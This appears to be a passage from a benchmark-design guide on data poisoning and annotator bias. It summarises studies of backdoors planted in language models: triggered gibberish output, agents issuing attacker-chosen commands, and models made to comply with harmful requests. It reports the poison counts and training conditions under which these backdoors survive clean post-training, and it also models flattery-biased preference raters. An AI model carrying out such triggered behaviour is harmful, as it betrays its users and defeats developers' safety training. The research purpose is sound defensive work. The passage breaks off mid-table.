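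With the poisoned share fixed at 1%, increasing the training set from 500 to 50,000 images lowered the convex polytope attack's success rate from 100% to 26%, but raised the clean-label backdoor's from 6% to 92% and feature collision's from 46% to 78%. The share of poisoned images therefore can't explain success by itself, and neither can their number, since the convex polytope attack became less successful as that number grew. Someone who tested the first two attacks on 500 images would rank them in the opposite order from someone who used 50,000, even though both could accurately report a 1% budget.

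Success also depends on the test setting. In a repeat of the experiment under the benchmark's own transfer rules, the clean-label backdoor's success rate never exceeded 5% at any dataset size. With the dataset fixed at 2,500 images, increasing the number of poisoned images from 25 to 250 raised feature collision's success rate from 22% to 93% in the white-box test, while neither backdoor exceeded 10%. A benchmark therefore can't use a single formula to convert results from one poisoning budget to another. It has to report both the number of poisoned images and the dataset size, and preferably vary both.

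### About 250 documents at every size

The difference between count and share matters a lot in practice for language models, because bigger models train on more text. If an attacker had to poison a fixed share of that text, poisoning would get harder as models grew.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* tested this by pretraining models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each model was trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently. The two smallest sizes were also trained on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions and trained each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72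 models.

The researchers used the gibberish backdoor described earlier and judged that a perplexity increase of 50 meant clearly degraded text. With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed at every model size. With 250, perplexity had risen by more than 200 at every size by the end of training. Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest.

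"Near-constant" is a fair description, though the results for 250 documents differed somewhat by model size. According to a summary by Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, the smallest model's perplexity rose latest and least, by about 240 compared with 400 to 500 for the 7B and 13B models. With 500 documents, the curves for all four sizes largely overlapped.

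In the main comparison, model size and dataset size grew together, so larger models might have offset the dilution of the poisoned documents by learning faster from each one. The runs on half and double the data varied the amount of clean text while keeping the model the same, and the backdoor still appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents. In a second experiment, which resumed the training of a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German, success also depended on the number of poisoned examples seen. However, the model needed more poisoned examples when many of them shared a batch, possibly because it then made fewer separate updates on poisoned data.

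The fine-tuning results were similar. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model, to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger followed them. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 training examples barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. In a language-switching test on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, with datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, ASR passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at each size. In a curve fitted to the fine-tuning results, the required number of poisoned examples barely grows, increasing with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size.

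Other training settings mattered much more than the amount of clean data. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, lowering the learning rate (how far each update moves the model) by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% ASR from 20 to 90. The order of the data mattered too. When all the poisoned examples came first, enough clean fine-tuning afterwards brought the ASR down to nearly zero. When they all came last, the attack worked with about 100 examples but not with 20, even though 20 had been enough at the start of training. The researchers had no good explanation for this difference. A benchmark that reports the number of poisoned examples without the learning rate and the order of the data leaves out settings that can determine whether the attack succeeds.

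Anthropic describes these attacks as "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors" and says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. The team chose gibberish partly because they could measure it right after pretraining. This made it practical to train 72 models, but the main experiments don't show whether a backdoor would still work after the further training that turns a raw model into a product.

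### Testing after clean post-training

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* follows the backdoor through that later training. The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% of the text poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. They started with supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, followed by DPO on safety preferences and then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command that would run the attacker's code.

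One kind of trigger was a rare string that the attacker must place where the agent will read it. The other was an ordinary string that could already be on the victim's machine. The table gives the mean ASR over three seeds for the stronger of two ways of writing the poisoned documents. It includes both the ASR for single samples and the ASR for at least one success in 32 samples.

| Trigger and measurement | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
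|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string, after pretraining, 32 samples | 8.0% | 2.9% | 30.2% |
| Ordinary string, finished agent, 32 samples | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Ordinary string, finished agent, single sample | 0.7% | 10.9% | 50.9% |
| Rare string, after pretraining, 32 samples | 0.4% | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| Rare string, finished agent, 32 samples | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |
| Rare string, finished agent, single sample | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.8% |

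Testing only the base model would usually have missed the backdoor. A base model hasn't yet learned the chat format that the test prompts use, so it rarely produces a proper command. The backdoor appears once supervised fine-tuning teaches it the format. For the ordinary trigger at 4B, the 32-sample rate averaged 30.2% before fine-tuning, 92.0% after it, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% at the end. The seeds varied widely before fine-tuning, with one already at 85.0% and the other two at 1.3% and about 4%.

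Results also varied widely between seeds in the finished agents. The three results for the ordinary trigger ranged from 0.5% to 30.6% at 0.6B and from 24.4% to 83.5% at 1.7B. They were close only at 4B, where they ranged from 87.9% to 96.7%.

Both controls came out clean, but in the test of poisoned models on prompts without the trigger, only the rare-string prompts had matching trigger-free versions. The test therefore doesn't show whether models with ordinary-string triggers would also react to strings that merely resemble the trigger. Any benchmark with an ordinary-looking trigger needs a check for this, such as the near-trigger accuracy measure in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

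Capability tests did not reveal the poisoning either. At 4B parameters, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the control. The finished poisoned agents picked the right first word of a command 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the control, and matched the whole reference command 11.5% of the time, compared with 11.9%.

The other method of writing the poisoned documents used the same budget, but at 4B with the ordinary trigger it reached only 3.2% over 32 samples, compared with 92.7% for the stronger method. A budget therefore indicates little about an attack's strength unless the poison is also fixed.

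### Count, share and model size

The results of the two pretraining studies seem to conflict. In one, 250 documents were enough at every model size, but in the other, the same number produced no successes in any of the five combinations of model size and trigger that the researchers tried.

Part of the difference is that documents vary in length. The gibberish documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to about 420,000 tokens. In the agent study, 50,000 documents made up 0.01% of 100 billion tokens, or about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them came to about 50,000 tokens. The closest match by length is therefore the agent study's runs with 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens. These did slightly better, but never got above 1.4% in the finished agent. Anthropic makes the related point that an attacker who could guarantee one poisoned page in the dataset could simply make the page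 longer. Benchmarks should report the number of poisoned tokens as well as the number of poisoned documents.

The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in the target behaviour and the later training. To produce gibberish, a model's output only has to become incoherent. Issuing a particular command inside a chat format that was absent from the poisoned data is harder to learn, and the behaviour then has to persist through three more training stages. Because the two studies differ in both respects, comparing them can't show how much each contributes.

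| | Gibberish backdoor | Command backdoor, main runs |
|---|---|---|
| Model sizes | 600M to 13B | 0.6B to 4B |
| Clean data | Grows with the model, with extra runs at half and double | 100 billion tokens at every size |
| Poison | 100, 250 or 500 documents | 0.1% of tokens, about 500,000 documents |
| When tested | During and after pretraining | After every stage |
| What varies independently | Count, and clean data at the two smaller sizes | Model size |

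The gibberish study can separate the effect of poison count from that of poison share, at least for the simple behaviours it tested. The main runs of the agent study cannot, because every model saw the same count and the same share. Those runs do compare model sizes, and attack success rose with size for both triggers. However, the models also differed in how much they trained relative to their size. Each trained on 100 billion tokens, which is about 167 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 25 for the largest.

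The agent study also includes smaller runs in which the training data did grow with the model. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, success over 32 samples was 0.6% at 0.6B, 20.8% at 1.7B and 0.8% at 4B. The 1.7B result is hard to explain, because the main runs at that size used about ten times as many poisoned documents, making up four times the share of the training data, yet averaged only 4.0%, with no seed above 9.4%. The shorter training (40 billion tokens instead of 100 billion) may have increased the poison's effect, or the 20.8% may have come from one lucky seed, but each setting was run only once, so it is impossible to tell.

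Other attacks also tend to work better on bigger models. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) used 30 poisoned datasets of 10,000 examples, each meant to make a model favour a particular public figure. More of them had that effect on a 27-billion-parameter model than on versions with 12 or 4 billion. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) poisoned the training data of reasoning models, and its success rate rose with model size and the number of passes through the data. The rate also rose from 0% with clean data to over 80% when 2% of the data was poisoned, with little effect on benchmark scores.

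The share of data corrupted remains the natural measure when the poison is meant to make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the pretraining text and measured Δ, the relative rise in perplexity on clean text compared with a matched clean model. The results roughly followed a power law, Δ ≈ C × ε^a, where C and a are fitted constants.

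The fitted values of a were not whole numbers, and they varied with model size and training time, although simple theory predicts a = 2. If the training loss is a smooth function of ε, a small amount of poison moves the model's parameters by a distance proportional to ε. Near a minimum, the loss rises with the square of that distance, so halving the poison should cut the damage to a quarter. In a simplified regression model that Halder and colleagues solved exactly, the exponent depends on how much data there is relative to the number of parameters. For one setting of that model, it is 0.6 when the two grow in proportion and 1.33 when data are plentiful. Halving the poison would remove about a third of the damage in the first case and 60% in the second. A benchmark therefore can't measure general damage at one share of poisoned data and extrapolate to others.

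### Poisoning more than one stage

A developer may take data from different outsiders at each training stage, and poison at one stage can affect the next. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave an attacker separate budgets for poisoning supervised fine-tuning data and preference data. The attacker's backdoor made four chat models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters comply with harmful requests.

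Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples in the fine-tuning data produced an ASR above 90% immediately after fine-tuning. Preference training on clean data then reduced the ASR to nearly zero, whether the researchers used DPO or trained a reward model and optimised against it with PPO, a reinforcement-learning method. Anyone who stopped testing at that point would conclude that the backdoor was gone.

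In the PPO pipeline, poisoning only the reward model's data had almost no effect, even with 5% of the pairs corrupted. When both stages were poisoned, the attack worked on the larger models, but it failed on the 1.7B model even at 10%. Sanderson and colleagues call the misleading result from testing each stage alone the "single-attacker illusion".

The evidence for DPO is weaker. On the 1.7B model, poisoning both 0.5% of the refusal examples and 1% of the preference pairs gave an ASR of 100%. Poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs alone gave 92.8%, and poisoning up to 4% of the refusal examples alone gave 0%. The researchers present this as splitting a fixed budget of 1.5%, but the percentages refer to different datasets, so their sum isn't meaningful. Half a percent of the 4,500 refusal examples is about 22 examples, less than 0.1% of all the fine-tuning data. Different seeds can also produce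 a gap of seven points.

DPO almost removed this backdoor but left the one in the agent study untouched, although both studies used safety preferences from the same source. The most likely reason is that the backdoors have different target behaviours. Safety preferences train a model to refuse harmful requests, which directly opposes the first backdoor, but they have little to do with which command an agent types when someone asks for help with a server. The agent backdoor also entered at an earlier stage, which may matter too. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports a result that fits the first explanation. Fine-tuning the language-switching models on 50 to 100 examples of answering in English even when the question was in German considerably weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Benchmark reports should therefore state whether the clean post-training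 data cover the target behaviour, because backdoors persist much more easily when they don't.

Clean training can strengthen a backdoor. Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, planted a behavior that also raised a model's score on its training tasks. After fine-tuning, the behavior appeared in at most 0.2% of responses. The researchers then ran ordinary reinforcement learning on clean data. In Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, the behavior didn't appear on the training prompts for the first 144 steps, then climbed to nearly 100% by step 300. On prompts of a different kind, it reached about 20%. When the fine-tuning data contained less poison, the same reinforcement learning did not amplify the behavior. A benchmark therefore has to test the final model, which is the one people will use, even when every earlier checkpoint looked clean.

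### A dose-response grid

Testing a single poisoning budget doesn't show how a model's resistance changes with the amount of poisoned data. It's better to vary both the number of poisoned examples and the dataset size, as in this grid for a backdoor planted in fine-tuning data. The percentages are the share of examples poisoned.

| Total training examples | Control | 10 poisoned | 100 poisoned | 1,000 poisoned |
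|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 0% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

Within a column, the count stays the same while the share falls a hundredfold. Along a diagonal running down to the right, the share stays the same while the count rises, so 0.1% appears three times. The attack's success depends on the count if the ASR is steady down the columns, and on the share if it is steady along the diagonals. Schwarzschild and colleagues' results suggest that some attacks will show neither pattern.

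The grid has 12 cells, so three seeds would take 36 training runs for each model size. Running every cell once and then adding runs only where the ASR is intermediate would take less compute, and those are the cells where results vary most between seeds. If 10 poisoned examples give an ASR of 2% and 100 give 95%, the next runs should use 20 and 50. The learning rate, batch size, number of passes through the data and length of the poisoned examples should stay the same across runs, with the poison at random positions.

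To test the effect of model size, the builder can repeat the middle row on identical data with at least two other model sizes. A second comparison, in which the data grow with the model, is closer to what developers do but can't separate the effect of model size from that of data size. Pretraining runs cost far more, so the builder may be able to afford only two dataset sizes and three doses measured in tokens.

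In every run, the builder should save the model after each training stage and run the same tests on every saved version, including the control's. If the attacker can reach two stages, the builder also needs four versions of the pipeline, with poison in neither stage, only the first, only the second, and both. The report should give the number of poisoned examples separately for each stage. A later section covers the details that determine how many preference pairs to poison.

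Annotator bias needs a different scale because biased labels can outweigh the correct ones. The benchmark should specify both the share of affected items that the annotator mislabels, for example 0%, 10%, 20% and 40%, and how common those items are in the dataset.

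## Injecting a known annotator bias into class labels

A benchmark builder injects annotator bias by starting with trustworthy labels and changing some of them according to a rule that imitates a prejudiced annotator. The rule has to specify which items the annotator gets wrong as well as how many, because the same number of errors can leave a classifier unharmed or make it wrong about an entire group, depending on which items are mislabeled.

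### The same 1,200 errors, spread out or concentrated

Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 restaurant reviews, half of them positive, and 1,200 have the wrong label. If the errors fall at random, about 12% of the labels are wrong for every kind of review. The correct label is still the more common one within each kind, so the best classifier anyone could learn from these labels makes no mistakes.

Now suppose all 1,200 errors fall on 2,000 positive reviews written in slang, which the annotators tend to mark as negative. Then 60% of the labels in that group are wrong. A learner that follows the majority label for each kind of review will call all 2,000 of them negative. It gets the other 8,000 reviews right, so it scores 80% against gold labels.

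A test set with the same biased labels hides the problem, because the learner outscores a model that classifies every review correctly. The learner is wrong about a fifth of the reviews, but it scores 92% because its predictions match the labels of the 8,000 reviews outside the group and the 1,200 wrong labels within it. The correct model's predictions match the same 8,000 labels but only the 800 correct labels in the group, so it scores 88%.

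The example assumes that the learner can recognise slang. If it couldn't, the 1,200 wrong labels would amount to 24% noise across the 5,000 positive reviews, and the learner would still classify all 5,000 correctly.

It also assumes that the correct label is always clear from the text. When it isn't, a weaker bias is enough to reverse the majority, as in the earlier example where 40% of the positive labels were flipped. If careful annotators would mark a certain kind of review positive with probability p, biased ones reverse the majority once they flip more than 1 − 1/(2p) of those positive labels. That threshold is 50% when p is 1, 37.5% when p is 0.8 and about 17% when p is 0.6.

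### Simulating a biased annotator

Every simulation needs random label noise as a comparison. With K possible labels and an error rate δ, an item keeps its correct label with probability 1 − δ and receives each wrong label with probability δ/(K − 1).

The simplest biased annotator has a confusion matrix, a table of how often the annotator turns each true label into each other label:

P(label = j | true label = i, annotator = r) = T_r(i, j), where each row of T_r adds up to 1.

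An annotator who marks 30% of positive reviews as negative, but only 5% of negative ones as positive, has a confusion matrix with rows (0.70, 0.30) and (0.05, 0.95). In 1979, Dawid and Skene introduced a method for estimating such matrices. The probabilities in a confusion matrix depend only on the true label, so it can't represent an annotator's bias against reviews that contain slang.

With many classes, benchmark builders often copy the pattern of errors from a trained classifier. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) fixes the total error rate η and flips class a to class b with probability η × exp(T_ab) / Σ exp(T_ak), where T is the classifier's confusion matrix and the sum covers all wrong classes k. The exponential makes the result depend on the scale of T. If T contains proportions, an entry of 0.10 gets only 1.1 times the weight of an entry of 0, so the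 errors are almost uniform. If T contains counts, an entry of 100 gets practically all the errors. Dividing each entry by the total for the wrong classes in its row, instead of using the exponential, keeps the observed proportions.

For a bias that depends on a feature of the item, the error rate can follow a logistic curve:

P(wrong label | item x) = σ(a + b × g(x)),

where g(x) is 1 if the item has the feature and 0 otherwise, a sets the ordinary error rate and b sets the strength of the bias. With a = −1.5 and b = 2, the annotator mislabels 18% of ordinary items and 62% of items with the feature. If the annotator is prejudiced against slang, the builder adds b only for slangy reviews that are truly positive.

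Models can also simulate annotators. In *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise*, Gu, Masotto and colleagues (2021) trained a varied pool of "rater" models on about half of a dataset and had them label the other half. For each item, they picked one rater's label at random. A label's probability therefore depends on the item, its true label and the rater, P(label | x, true label, r). These raters make most of their mistakes on hard items, which is more realistic than random flipping, but they have no particular bias unless the benchmark's builder adds one.

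A bias can also depend on the group that an item concerns, such as the sex of a patient. Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, give each group z two error rates:

- ε⁺_z = P(labelled negative | truly positive, group z)
- ε⁻_z = P(labelled positive | truly negative, group z)

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, set all of these to zero except ε⁺ for the disadvantaged group, which they call the flip factor, f. They measured the gap in true positive rate (the share of truly positive items that the model labels positive) between the advantaged and disadvantaged groups. For four of their datasets, the table gives the average gap over ten runs, in percentage points, and how well the other features predict the group, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

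| Dataset | Predictability of group | f = 0 | f = 0.2 | f = 0.8 | f = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, by gender | 0.998 | 1 | 9 | 40 | 48 |
| Income, by gender | 0.935 | 8 | 21 | 52 | 55 |
| Reoffending, by ethnicity | 0.694 | 17 | 21 | 21 | 15 |
| Employment, by ethnicity | 0.682 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 9 |

The small changes in the last two rows don't mean those models resisted the bias. When the group is hard to predict from the other features, a model can't confine its errors to that group. On the employment data, the true positive rate fell for the advantaged group too, which kept the gap small. A benchmark should therefore report each group's true positive rate, the gap between them, and how well the other features predict the group.

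The remaining method mixes biased and ordinary annotators. If a share q of the pool is biased, and each item goes to one randomly chosen annotator, then

P(wrong label | x) = q × e_biased(x) + (1 − q) × e_ordinary(x),

where each e is an error rate from one of the other models. A pool in which 30% of annotators always mislabel slangy praise then produces the same kind of dataset as one in which everybody mislabels it 30% of the time. The two differ only if the builder keeps the annotators' identities or collects several labels per item. Suppose three annotators vote on each item and only the biased ones make mistakes. The majority is wrong with probability 3q² − 2q³. Voting cuts the error rate from 30% to 21.6% when 30% of the pool is biased, but raises it from 60% to 64.8% when 60% is. A benchmark for methods that estimate each annotator's reliability therefore has to publish the individual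 labels.

### Why an annotator's accuracy is a poor guide

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated a medical study that relies on an AI annotator. In 10,000 invented patient records, a new drug raises the log-odds of a side effect by exactly 1.0 compared with an older drug. Yang and Wang had three simulated annotators mark which records mention the side effect, then estimated the drug's effect from each set of labels.

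| Annotator's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Flips any label 15% of the time | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of side effects with the new drug, 1% with the old | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of side effects with the new drug, 30% with the old | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The two systematic annotators made fewer than half as many mistakes as the random one, yet they distorted the estimate more, by 0.63 and 0.43 compared with 0.38. The gap between 0.43 and 0.38 is small and comes from a single simulated dataset. The direction of the errors is more informative, because random errors pull the estimate towards zero, whereas systematic ones can make the drug look safer or more dangerous than it is.

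Random errors also do harm here. A 15% flip rate would leave the best classifier unchanged, but it shrinks the estimated effect by more than a third. A benchmark for data intended for statistical analysis should therefore measure the error in the estimate as well as classification accuracy.

Yang and Wang also had eight real language models score student essays from a trial of a reading programme. The estimated benefit ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, compared with 0.44 from the original human graders. The model whose scores correlated best with the humans' did not give the closest estimate.

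Concentrated errors also seem to be worse than random ones for training classifiers. *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels* (2025) compares random errors, errors that relabel one class as another fixed class, and errors on tightly clustered items. In one set of results, test accuracy was 88.6% with random errors, 82.5% with class-to-class errors and 79.4% with clustered ones. In another, it was 89.9%, 89.4% and 86.0%.

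The pattern of label errors can determine whether a method for handling noisy labels appears to work. In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) degraded photographs with blur, visual noise or fog, and used four models' guesses about the degraded images as labels. Heavy degradation often led the models to give images from many different classes the same wrong label. With one kind of visual noise, the share of images labelled "frog" rose by 22 percentage points, and only 24% of the images with that label showed frogs.

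The results were compared with the dataset that Gu, Masotto and colleagues built from fallible raters. The figures below show accuracy on clean test images after training on undegraded images with the wrong labels. Co-Teaching and DivideMix are two well-known methods for learning from noisy labels.

| Source of errors | Labels wrong | Ordinary training | Co-Teaching | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
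| Fallible raters | 47.8% | 63.3% | 65.8% | 57.8% |
| Visual noise | 49.2% | 60.6% | 44.9% | 45.8% |

Both methods treat examples with a high training loss as suspect because they assume that a network finds wrongly labelled examples harder to fit. Annotator bias breaks this assumption because its errors follow a pattern the network can learn. With up to about 20% of labels wrong, errors with and without such a pattern gave similar results, so a benchmark that stopped there would not have shown the difference.

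Realistic errors can be harder or easier to learn from than random ones, depending on the task. Gu, Masotto and colleagues compared simulated raters with random label flips at the same error rates. Most methods did worse with the simulated raters on two-class tasks, but better on a task with 100 classes. The raters' mistakes on two-class tasks fall near the boundary that the model has to learn, while those on the 100-class task mostly swap similar classes, such as two mammals, and leave the broader distinctions intact.

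### Setting the error rates from real annotations

To calibrate a simulated annotator, the builder needs real annotators' labels for items that also have gold labels (a later section covers how to obtain those). Counting mistakes by annotator, true label and group gives the error rates directly, but estimating a 20% error rate to within 5 points takes about 250 items per combination. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) recommends stratifying the gold-labelled subset by any subgroup that matters to the analysis, since a simple random sample may contain few items from a small group.

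When annotators have labelled too few items each, a statistical model can pool information across them. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, split labelling error into three parts:

error = β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

Here β_j is the difficulty of item j, ρ_i is the stable tendency of annotator i, and σ_ijt is the effect of the situation on occasion t, such as tiredness or distraction. These terms add up on the log-odds scale, so a logistic function converts their sum into a probability of error.

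They fitted a model of this kind to 500 sentence pairs, for which four annotators had judged whether one sentence follows from the other. A typical label had an 18% chance of differing from the consensus. The standard deviation was 0.74 between items, 0.30 between annotators and 0.22 between occasions. The error rate therefore rises to about 32% for an item one standard deviation harder than average, and to about 23% for an annotator one standard deviation worse than average.

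A simulator can generate realistic ordinary mistakes by drawing the three parts from normal distributions with those spreads. But none of the parts favours a particular label, so the builder still has to add the bias as a separate term, like b × g(x) above. The spread between annotators is very uncertain because it comes from only four people.

The results also depend on what counts as an error. Two months after labelling, the annotators reviewed everyone's labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing whose they were. When Chew and colleagues counted a label as wrong only if the annotator who gave it later rejected it, the spread between annotators rose to 1.19 and the spread between items fell to 0.05. Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of error by the consensus standard, but roughly a third lower odds by the annotators' own standard. The ninefold figure may be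 too high because the ambiguity measure came partly from the annotations themselves. Chew and colleagues concluded that much of the disagreement reflected stable differences in interpretation.

It's safer to inject bias into items on which careful annotators agree, because a model that adopts a reasonable minority reading of a disputed item will look biased.

### Checking the simulation against natural errors

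A simulated annotator can match the real error rate and still make mistakes that no person would. Simulated labels can be checked against CIFAR-10H, which contains about 50 human labels for each of 10,000 small photographs. Gu, Masotto and colleagues measured the distance between the two sets of labels by taking half the sum of the absolute differences between their distributions for each image, then averaging over all images, so identical datasets have a distance of 0. Only 4.8% of the human labels were wrong, so they first increased the share of human errors to match each simulation.

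With 13% of labels wrong, the distance was 0.207 for random flipping, 0.196 for a single confusion matrix and 0.180 for the rater models. With 52% wrong, the distances were 0.787, 0.766 and 0.742, and the intervals for the confusion matrix and the rater models overlapped. Rater models are therefore only modestly more realistic than the alternatives.

Islam and colleagues report much smaller distances for their degraded images, for example 0.507 with 49% of labels wrong. These distances may not be comparable with the ones they give for the rater models, which are identical to the 2021 figures. The 2021 figures were based on the adjusted human labels, and Islam and colleagues describe no such adjustment for their own dataset.

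Other datasets with natural errors include Clothing1M, Food-101N, WebVision and CivilComments. The amount and type of error in these datasets are fixed, and only a small part of Food-101N has clean labels. WebVision's labels come from web searches, so its errors may not resemble an annotator's.

Natural data are better for checking a simulation than for replacing it. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) combines a simulation, where the truth is known by construction, with a study of real crowdworkers' labels on Wikipedia comments, where the "truth" is only the judgement of a reference panel. A benchmark builder can also use both and check whether the methods that do best in simulation also do best on the natural data. If they don't, the simulated bias is probably missing something important.

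### What to report

A benchmark should report accuracy on gold labels separately for the group that the bias targets and for everyone else. Recorded labels can make a model look fair when it isn't. Wang and colleagues give an example in which one group is labelled cleanly and a quarter of the other group's labels are wrong. The classifier appears to find 50% of the positive cases in both groups when judged by the recorded labels, but the true labels show that it finds 67% in the mislabelled group and still 50% in the clean one.

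They also give a formula for recovering the true rate from the recorded labels, but it assumes that the model's predictions contain no information about the true label beyond what the recorded label provides. In their example, the formula gives 42% for the second group instead of 67%. Measuring on gold labels avoids this problem.

The benchmark should also report agreement with the injected bias, measured only where the bias conflicts with the truth:

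bias agreement = conflict items that receive the biased label ÷ all conflict items

A conflict item is a test item whose gold label differs from the one the injected rule favours, such as a positive review in slang. With two labels, bias agreement is the error rate on those items. With more labels, it can be lower than the error rate, because a model can be wrong without giving the label that the bias favours. The results should also include the control model's bias agreement.

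Both measures should be plotted against the strength of the bias. This is how they would look in the restaurant example for the learner that follows the majority label, as the share of mislabelled reviews in the slang group varies.

| Share of group mislabelled | Learner's accuracy on gold labels | Bias agreement | Learner's accuracy on biased labels | Truthful model's accuracy on biased labels |
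|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 0% | 96% | 96% |
| 40% | 100% | 0% | 92% | 92% |
| 60% | 80% | 100% | 92% | 88% |
| 80% | 80% | 100% | 96% | 84% |

The learner scores 92% on the biased labels whether 40% or 60% of the group is mislabelled, but its accuracy on gold labels is 20 points lower at 60%. At 80%, its score on the biased labels goes back up. Real models usually change more gradually, because some reviews are clearer than others, so it makes sense to do extra training runs in the range where bias agreement rises fastest.

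At each bias strength, the builder should also train a model on data with the same number of randomly placed label errors. If that model does equally badly on the slang group, the cause is the number of wrong labels rather than the bias. The validation data that developers use to choose settings should carry the same bias as the training data, as in the experiments by Ceccon and colleagues, because a developer with biased annotators would rarely have a clean validation set.

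## Injecting a known annotator bias into preference comparisons

A preference label records only which of two responses a rater liked better, so it isn't right or wrong the way a class label is. Fair raters also disagree about close pairs, so a biased rater can easily look like one with unusual taste. To inject a bias of known size, the benchmark builder needs a model of how fair raters choose and a term that shifts those choices in one direction.

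### Adding a bias term to the Bradley-Terry model

The formula σ(r(A) − r(B)), which developers use to train reward models, is called the Bradley-Terry model. A biased rater also reacts to some feature f that has nothing to do with quality:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + b × (f(A) − f(B)))

For flattery, f is 1 if the response flatters the user and 0 otherwise. For length, f could be the number of words divided by 100. The strength of the bias is b, in the same units as the reward.

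Suppose a flattering response scores 0.5 lower than a plain one. An unbiased rater prefers the flattering response σ(−0.5) = 38% of the time, while a rater whose bias adds 1.0 to its score prefers it σ(0.5) = 62% of the time. If 20% of raters are biased, the pool prefers it 0.8 × 38% + 0.2 × 62%, or about 43% of the time. A reward model fit to this rate learns a gap of about 0.3 instead of 0.5.

| Flattering response compared with the plain one | Fair rater prefers it | Biased rater prefers it | Pooled | Learned gap |
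|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse by 0.5 | 38% | 62% | 43% | −0.30 |
| Equally good | 50% | 73% | 55% | +0.19 |
| Better by 0.5 | 62% | 82% | 66% | +0.67 |

The reward model has in effect learned a bonus of about 0.2 for flattery. It still ranks the first and third kinds of pair correctly, so ranking accuracy on pairs with a clear winner would not change. Pairs in which both responses flatter, or neither does, are unaffected. A stronger bias can reverse a ranking with fewer biased raters. At b = 1.0, half the pool has to be biased before the worse response ranks higher, but at b = 3.0 about 22% is enough.

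More comparisons from the same raters can't reveal the bias, because the data would look the same if r + b × f were the true reward function and flattery really were worth something. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) proved in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* that a method can recover the features all raters care about if the raters have different biases and several other assumptions hold. A bias that every rater shares remains indistinguishable from a real preference. A benchmark for methods that use raters' identities should therefore include one dataset in which only some raters have the bias and another in which all of them do.

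The number of labels a bias changes depends on how far apart the responses are, as well as on b. In a synthetic experiment in *ABC-Align* (2026), each response is a list of 20 random numbers, and the true reward is a weighted sum of them. A biased teacher adds μ times a random direction to the weights. The true weights have a typical length of about 4.5, so by simple geometry a bias of μ = 1 changes only about 7% of the teacher's choices, while μ = 4.5 changes about a quarter. Benchmarks should report both the strength of the bias and the share of labels it changes.

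### Experiments with flattery and formatting

A bias can also be injected by leaving the labels alone and adding the feature to the responses. If the builder adds a flattering phrase to one response in a pair, choosing the preferred response with probability α, the phrase's bonus under Bayes' rule is ln(α/(1 − α)). That is 0.85 for α = 70%, 1.39 for α = 80% and zero for α = 50%. The share of pairs that contain the phrase, γ, affects the amount of evidence in the training data but not the size of the bonus that an ideal learner would infer.

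Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, used this design to test a debiasing method called DIR. During training, DIR penalises the reward model if a small auxiliary classifier can tell from its internal state which response has the biased feature. They compared it with an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model and with InfoRM, which compresses the internal state without targeting a particular feature. All were tested on ordinary pairs and on the same pairs with the phrase added to the worse response. These are the accuracies when 80% of the training pairs contained the phrase:

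| How often the preferred response had the phrase | Test pairs | Ordinary model | InfoRM | DIR |
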